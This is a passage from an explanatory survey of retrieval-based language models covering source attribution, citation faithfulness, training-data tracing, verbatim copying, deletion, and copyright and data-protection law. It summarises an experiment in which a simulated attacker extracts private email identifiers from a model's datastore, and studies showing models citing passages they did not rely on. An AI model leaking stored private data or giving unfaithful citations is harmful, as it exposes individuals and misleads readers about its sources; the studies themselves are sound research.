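The share of the output that can be traced to its sources ranges from 33.2% to 95.5%, and the average span from 3.0 to 27.9 tokens. The smallest model has the highest figures, probably because its check was the most lenient and let it copy long stretches of text.

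High traceability did not make the text more accurate. The smallest model's biographies were 95.5% traceable but had a factual score of 38.9. The same model scored 56.5 with passages in its prompt and no copying.

Li and colleagues write that the reference for a copied span is accurate because the text comes directly from the corpus. The reference does correctly identify where the span came from, but that source may not support the new sentence. In the earlier example of NEST's check, the program rejected "1861", the date of Silas Marner, in a sentence about Middlemarch. With a more lenient check, it would have copied the date. The sentence would then have been false, even though the date matched the source exactly and the reference led to a reliable document.

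A copied phrase can also lose a qualification. For example, a program could copy "the drug is safe for children" from the sentence "No trial has shown that the drug is safe for children". A link to the source helps only if the reader checks the words around the copied phrase. This is harder when the copied spans are very short, because one sentence may combine pieces of several documents.

### Citations for passages in the prompt

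A system that puts passages in the prompt usually asks the model to cite them. The model predicts these citations in the same way as the rest of the text, so they are not a record of what it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the answer depended on the passage. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training might answer "Berlin" and then cite a passage that agrees, which would be correct but not faithful. It might also cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

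Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation switches from one passage to another. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again.

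In one case, the model cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Citations moved in this way for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 25 of 864 (3%) on a set of web questions. Three versions of the model trained to search by rewarding correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Few real passages contain a stray fragment of the model's own answer, so the test is better evidence that matching words attract citations than of how often ordinary citations are wrong.

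### Finding sources after the answer

Some methods look for sources afterwards, without changing the model's predictions. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a datastore to trace individual words in the answer back to the text in the prompt. Once the model has answered, the program builds a small datastore from that text, with one entry per token. For each token of the answer, it finds the nearest entries and divides the credit using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

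To compute it, imagine adding the entries to an empty store one at a time. An entry gains a point if adding it makes the store's nearest neighbour predict the right token, and loses a point if adding it makes the prediction wrong. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For the three Middlemarch neighbours there are six orders:

| Entry | Squared distance | Shapley value for "George" |
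|---|---|---|
| George | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Mary | 1.5 | −1/6 = −0.17 |
| George | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The farther "George" gains a point only in the two orders in which it comes first. "Mary" loses a point when it comes after the farther "George" and before the closer one. Unlike the retrieved share, the method can therefore show that an entry counted against a word. An entry can gain credit only if its token exactly matches the one in the answer, so "writer" in the prompt gets no credit for "author" in the answer.

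TokenShapley's values explain the small datastore's predictions, not those of the language model that wrote the answer. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the values also identify text that matters to the language model by removing the top-ranked sentences from the prompt and measuring how far the log-probability of the same answer fell. On 1,000 news articles with Llama-3-8B, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.72 for a method that compares hidden vectors, and 1.38 for ContextCite, which learns from how the model responds when parts of the prompt are missing. TokenShapley therefore finds text that matters to the model, but testing the model directly works better if there is enough compute for the runs.

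It was better at identifying the right passage for key words that people had labelled. With Llama-3-8B, it was right 92.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 83.9% for comparing hidden vectors.

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), short for localised attribution queries, finds source passages that support a specific part of an answer. The reader highlights that part, and the program rewrites it as a statement that makes sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". It then searches the source documents for the shortest passages that support the statement. The best version used a large language model to pick them.

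For summaries of several news articles, pointing readers to selected passages instead of full articles cut the text to check from an average of 1,682 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But an automatic checker found that the selected passages supported only 49.7% of the rewritten statements, while the full articles supported 84.5%. In a manual check of 20 examples, the figures were 39.0% and 91.5%. The selected passages often left out context. For example, one set covered the issues raised at a hearing but omitted that it concerned the Supreme Court. Hirsch and colleagues warn that such errors can make the link between a statement and its source look stronger or weaker than it is.

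### Matching output with training data

The methods above cannot trace what a model learned in training. If the training data is public, a program can search that data for wording that appears in the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in an average of 4.5 seconds for a response of about 450 tokens.

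The search is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a stretch of the response, the program looks up where that stretch would fall in the list. The longest match must start at one of the two entries next to that place, so one search of about 40 steps is enough for each part of the index.

The program then discards ordinary phrases by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeping the matches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. For example, three common tokens with frequencies of 5%, 3% and 2% have a product of 0.00003, while two tokens that each occur once in a million have a product of one trillionth. For each match it keeps, the program fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the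 question and response.

A match proves that the words occur in the training data, but not that a particular document caused the output. Many documents may contain the phrase, and the model might have written it without any one of them. If the phrase is long and unusual, the model probably learned it from the training data, but short matches are often phrases that anyone might write. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes, supporting evidence or citations.

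The matched documents are also not always relevant to the response. An automatic grader judged 55% of the top five relevant. In an example from *InfiniSearch* (2026), OLMoTrace matched a list of symptoms to documents that contained the same list but were about different causes.

OLMoTrace's highlighting can also mislead. It merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in any single document, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out. If one document contains "in the summer of 1871" and another "of 1871 the author", OLMoTrace could highlight "in the summer of 1871 the author" as one stretch.

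A model can paraphrase its sources, so text without a match is not necessarily original. In computer code, renaming the variables is enough to break a long match into short pieces that many files share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace on such code with a method designed for altered code. OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than the other method did, except for very short snippets.

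### Estimating and testing influence

Other methods estimate which training texts influenced an output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) counts a training text as influential if it would change the model's weights in a similar direction to the change that would make the output more probable. The paper applies this method to a model with 8 billion weights and its 160 billion training tokens.

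When they trained the model for one more step on each of the top texts, the texts their method chose raised the probability of a fact more than those chosen by BM25, the keyword search. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Many of the influential texts only contained similar names or the same kind of relation, much as the sentence about Mahler raised the probability of "Carmen". The difference narrowed in larger models with more training.

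According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 finds known sources better than influence methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Scores also depend on the number of candidates searched. Chang and colleagues found that an earlier influence method scored 0.401 when picking out a supporting sentence from about 300 candidates, and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. A score of 1 would mean that a supporting sentence always came first.

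The most direct way to test whether a text caused an output is to remove the text and train again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports doing this for 177 email addresses that models had begun to reproduce after further training, although the new text did not repeat the addresses. The researchers removed new text containing names that appeared in the addresses and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the addresses were still memorised, so partial overlap was a good guide to the cause in this case.

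Retraining a whole model is rarely practical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its estimates by retraining. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, in which a model learns during training to output a label for the dataset an answer came from. The model has to predict this label, as it does a citation, and the label identifies a dataset rather than a document.

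## When is stored text repeated verbatim, and can it be removed?

A datastore keeps its text word for word, so a model that searches it can identify the documents behind its output and can also repeat them. Owners and private individuals may object, and the usual answer is that they can ask for their text to be removed from the store.

### How a lookup repeats a passage

A kNN-LM repeats a stored passage when its neighbours favour the next token of the same document many times in a row. How often this happens depends heavily on λ, the weight on the neighbours. Suppose that at each step all the neighbours agree on the stored token, and the base model gives that token a probability of 0.2. If the program draws each token at random according to the mixed probabilities, the chances are:

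| λ | Probability of each stored token | Chance of 20 stored tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no lookup) | 0.20 | 1 in 95 trillion |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 in 91 million |
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 1 in 700 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1 in 5 |

Copying is much more likely if the program always picks the most probable token. When the neighbours agree and λ is above 0.5, it always picks the stored token. When they agree and λ is 0.25, it picks another token only if the base model gives that token a probability above 0.53.

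Neighbours agree this strongly mainly when the current text nearly duplicates a stored one. In an example from *SILO Language Models*, a news article quotes a remark about a late-night wrestling show. The closest stored passage comes from another article with the same quotation and continues identically. In another example, an email says a television interview will be available until Friday, December 15. The closest stored email has almost the same wording but gives Wednesday, December 6, so a model that followed it would copy the wrong date.

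Copying can also sustain itself. After the model has written several tokens of a stored passage, its context resembles that passage more closely, so the next position in the same document is likely to be the nearest neighbour again. Retrieving more neighbours makes continued copying less likely, because entries from other documents receive some of the probability.

Systems that paste spans, such as NEST, can copy many tokens with a single decision. A model with a passage in its prompt can also recite it, but Zhang and colleagues found in tests that it does so less reliably. A copy with one wrong character is no longer verbatim, but the passage's author would still recognise it as a copy.

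### How this differs from memorisation

A network can repeat training text from its weights, without any store. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization across Neural Language Models*, found that this is more common when the model is larger, the text occurs more often in the training data or the prompt is longer. A store keeps text no matter how often it occurs, so adding one exposes rare text that the weights would probably have lost.

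A store also makes copying easier to control. The operator can compare the output with the stored text and stop the model after, say, 15 matching tokens in a row. To do the same for memorised text, the operator would need a searchable copy of the training data. Such a filter misses paraphrases and passages with small changes. It also has to be added separately, and the SILO researchers acknowledge that their system does not itself prevent copying from the store.

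### Private text in the store

In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested how much private text outsiders could recover when a company builds a store from its own emails and lets the public use the resulting model. They used about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as the private text and GPT-2 as the base model. The simulated attacker could ask the model to continue a text and see the perplexity it assigned to a text, but had no access to the weights or the store.

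The researchers counted the phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses the attacker recovered. They also counted generated texts that roughly matched a private email, meaning they scored above 0.5 on a measure of shared words in the same order. These texts were not necessarily verbatim copies.

| System | Perplexity on private emails | Identifiers recovered | Texts roughly recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
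| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with the emails in a store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with the emails in a store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a kNN-LM is more likely to leak private text than a model that was only trained on it. Their results support this for identifiers, though the difference is small (35 versus 28). For whole texts, the public model with a private store leaked slightly less than the fine-tuned model. The clearest finding is that the model leaked the most when the emails were used for both fine-tuning and the store.

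Raising λ and retrieving more neighbours both improved prediction. Raising λ leaked more identifiers, but retrieving more neighbours leaked fewer, probably because no small group of private entries then dominated the result.

The most effective defence was to replace private identifiers with random public ones before building the store and fine-tuning the model. The attacker then recovered none of the private identifiers, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. This works for information that a program can recognise, such as a phone number, but not for a sentence whose meaning is sensitive.

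To protect whole texts, Huang and colleagues replaced the emails in the store with public Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model then leaked 561 texts instead of 656, but its perplexity rose to 21.46, worse than with no store. They also used one network to compute the keys and another to process the user's text. When the second network had never seen the emails, the number of leaked texts fell to 54, but perplexity rose to 31.57, about as bad as the public model alone. They describe the protection of whole texts as an open problem and suggest combining their methods with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result, but they did not test this.

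These experiments used one small model and one collection of emails. Later work studied systems that put retrieved passages in the prompt. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, found that these systems can also leak text from their private stores, although adding retrieved text can reduce how much the model leaks from its training data.

### SILO: keeping risky text out of the weights

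*SILO Language Models* describes an attempt to manage legal risk by dividing text between the weights and the store. The researchers trained the network only on text that almost anyone may use, and kept copyrighted or private text in the store so they could delete it later.

They first assembled the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens from 17 sources, and sorted it by licence. They trained three models with 1.3 billion weights each:

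| Training text | Tokens in corpus (billions) | Average perplexity on 14 kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain only | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| Public domain and permissively licensed software | 99.6 | 17.3 |
| The above, plus text that requires credit to the author | 228.3 | 16.0 |
| Comparison: Pythia, trained mostly on riskier text | 331.9 | 11.4 |

Pythia is about the same size, with 1.4 billion weights, and took a similar amount of computation to train. The researchers left text that requires credit, such as Wikipedia, out of their main experiments because nobody has settled how a language model should give credit.

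The kind of text available is a problem, as well as the amount. By token count, the middle corpus is 59% code, 27% legal text, 2.9% books and 0.2% news. The model trained on it predicted court opinions about as well as Pythia did (5.7 against 5.6), but news much worse (23.3 against 12.0).

The researchers then gave this model a separate store for each of eight kinds of text, with up to 1.024 billion tokens in each. They compared a kNN-LM with a system that puts the best passage, found by keyword search, in the prompt. The perplexities were:

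| Test text | Model alone | With kNN-LM | With a passage in the prompt | Pythia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
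| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

On average, the kNN-LM closed about 90% of the gap to Pythia, but it beat Pythia on news, clinical notes and emails and closed only 28% of the gap on books. News stories reuse quotations and emails reuse templates, so some of the largest gains probably came from near-copies, as they did on WikiText-103. If so, the store helped most on the kinds of text where verbatim output is most likely.

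The comparison also favours SILO because Pythia had no store. When both models had one, Pythia did better. Lookup in a store of 410 million tokens also cut the speed on Wikipedia text from 1,829 tokens a second to 32, although the researchers attribute part of the slowdown to the machine's slow disk.

Putting retrieved passages in the prompt helped less because the base model has to interpret them, and this model had seen little text of that kind. In the NEST tests, which used a much larger model trained to follow instructions, retrieval in the prompt did better than a kNN-LM. The kNN-LM's advantage in SILO may therefore apply mainly to small models working outside their training domain.

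On ten classification tasks, the lookup raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, slightly above Pythia's 70.8%. Accuracy rose most on film reviews, from 55.1% to 79.0% on one set. It fell slightly, from 56.0% to 55.2%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The version with the lookup also counted several words for each label. Shi and colleagues found that this helped GPT-2 even without a lookup, so the store may be responsible for only part of the gain.

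Lookup also tends to do best on classification. Reasoning tests by Geng and colleagues suggest that SILO might not match Pythia on harder tasks, although those tests did not include SILO.

The researchers also acknowledge that they identified licences from the information attached to each source, which may be incomplete, and that a work in the public domain in the United States may still be under copyright elsewhere. They did not filter personal information from the corpus, and they warn that older, out-of-copyright books may make the model more likely to produce racist or otherwise offensive text.

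### The Harry Potter test

To show the effect of an author opting out, the researchers measured how well the model predicted each of the seven Harry Potter novels with different stores:

| System | Average perplexity on a Harry Potter novel |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 17.4 |
| With a store that includes the other six novels | 12.9 |
| With a store that includes none of them | 16.5 |
| Pythia alone | 10.1 |

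Removing the novels undid most of the improvement. The remaining gain, from 17.4 to 16.5, came from other books in the store.

This experiment tested how much an author's other books help a model predict a new one. The novel being predicted was never in the store, so the experiment did not test whether the model could repeat a stored book or whether deletion would stop it. Even at the lower perplexity of 12.9, a typical 100-token passage has a probability of about one in 10¹¹¹, which is far from verbatim copying. A direct test would store a novel, prompt the model with its opening lines and compare the output before and after deleting the novel.

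### What deletion removes

SILO's researchers write that deleted text is "guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions". This is true of the lookup itself. Once the program has deleted a document's entries, no search can return them, and the neighbours' probabilities come entirely from other entries. But the text may remain elsewhere in the system:

| Where it may remain | Why deleting the entries is not enough | What would remove it |
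|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its weights may have memorised the text | Training again without the text |
| Other documents in the store | They may quote or reprint it | Searching the store for matching passages |
| Keys of the next document | If the network read all the documents as one stream, these keys also encode the end of the deleted one | Recomputing the keys |
| Merged entries | Their counts still include the deleted tokens | Rebuilding the merged store |
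| A network distilled from the store | It learned to imitate predictions based on the text | Rebuilding the training data and retraining |
| Saved outputs | The model may have repeated the text in earlier answers | Deleting those answers, especially if they feed a new store |

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, most of the leakage came from the network's weights. After they replaced the private identifiers in the store, a network trained on the original emails still leaked between 16 and 23 of them. Replacing the whole store with public text reduced the number of leaked emails by only 14.5%.

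SILO is designed to avoid this problem by never training its network on the riskier text. This protection depends on sorting the text correctly. A public-domain court opinion may quote a copyrighted article at length, and a program that checks only the opinion's licence would let the quotation into the training data.

Duplicate text in the store is probably the more common problem. If a newspaper asks an operator to delete an article, the store may still contain reprints from other sites. In the wrestling example, deleting one of the two articles would leave the same quotation in the other. Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases and translations are harder.

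Deleting stored text does not prevent the model from producing the same words. If the base model gives a stored token a probability of 0.2 and the neighbours give it 1, mixing them with a weight of λ = 0.25 on the neighbours gives 0.40. Without the entry, the probability falls, but to no less than 0.15. This is harmless for an ordinary phrase. For a rare phrase, such as a private address, the base model's probability should be close to zero unless the address was in its training data.

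### Does a store raise or lower copyright risk?

US copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

*SILO Language Models* argues for a store because the network learns only from text it is allowed to use, the system can credit its sources, and owners can withdraw their work. The paper argues that these features make a fair use defence more likely to succeed, but says that an operator may still need permission. It also suggests that some owners may allow their text in a store, from which they can later remove it, but not in training data.

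The argument against fair use is that a store holds complete copies. In a kNN-LM, reading the stored values in order gives the original text. Technology companies defend training by arguing that it turns the work into something new, but this is harder to argue for a system that looks up a passage and returns its next words. If the output is long enough to replace the original, it may also harm the owner's market. Credit and the right to opt out are not among the four fair-use factors, and a record of which document supplied which words could help the owner prove copying.

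Both arguments can be right about different parts of the system. Keeping text out of the weights reduces the risk from training, but keeping it in a store creates a separate risk that depends largely on what users see. Using stored text only to adjust the model's probabilities is probably easier to defend than copying paragraphs of it into the output, but the operator has copied the full text in both cases.

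### What US courts and officials have decided

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training concerned a search tool. The legal research company ROSS Intelligence had trained the tool on headnotes, which are summaries of legal points, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. According to TechSpot's *training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use* (2026), lawyers asked the tool legal questions and received relevant passages from court opinions.

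In February 2025, a trial judge ruled against ROSS in the first US decision on whether fair use covers AI training data (Jenner & Block, *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*). The judge reasoned that ROSS had taken the headnotes to make it easier to build a competitor (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision, finding that the 2,243 headnotes at issue were original enough for copyright protection and that ROSS's use was not fair (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

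The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and emphasised that it did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases.

The ruling matters for lookup models because ROSS's tool gave users passages from court opinions, not the headnotes it had copied, and this was not enough to make the use fair when the product competed with the source. A news chatbot with a store of newspaper articles would seem to face the same objection, and a further one if it displays the articles. The comparison is weaker for a system that does not compete with the works in its store.

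Reactions to the ruling differ. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges "asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

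The US Copyright Office addressed retrieval more directly in a May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, though the report does not bind courts. The Office considered fair use less likely when a system retrieves copyrighted works, such as news articles, and produces summaries or shortened versions than when it provides links.

News publishers have raised the same issue in lawsuits. In February 2025, a group including Condé Nast and The Atlantic sued the AI company Cohere, alleging that its chatbot retrieved their articles and gave users full copies, excerpts and summaries that served as substitutes. In November 2025, the judge let the claim about summaries proceed, without deciding whether Cohere had infringed copyright.

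### European copyright and the right to erasure

European copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use doctrine. One covers text and data mining, which means analysing large collections by computer. Owners can opt out of the commercial version of this exception.

In April 2025, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how these rules apply to chatbots. Like Company had sued Google over a chatbot answer that drew on one of the publisher's news articles. The Hungarian court asked whether displaying text partly identical to a press article counts as communicating it to the public, and whether training a chatbot involves copying that the text-mining exception covers. The first question matters most for lookup models because it concerns the text a system displays, however the system produced it.

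Data-protection law is separate from copyright and protects the people a text describes, even if someone else wrote or owns the text. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

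SILO argues that a store suits this law because an operator can find, correct and delete individual entries without retraining. But a person's request is harder to carry out than a publisher's, because a publisher can list its articles, while a person's details may be spread across many documents, some of which use a nickname or describe the person without a name.

Deleting all of the data from the store may still not be enough if the base model was trained on it too. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised against assuming that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators have to assess each case, including how easily someone could extract the data. An operator who receives an erasure request therefore needs to know both what is in the store and what the base model was trained on.
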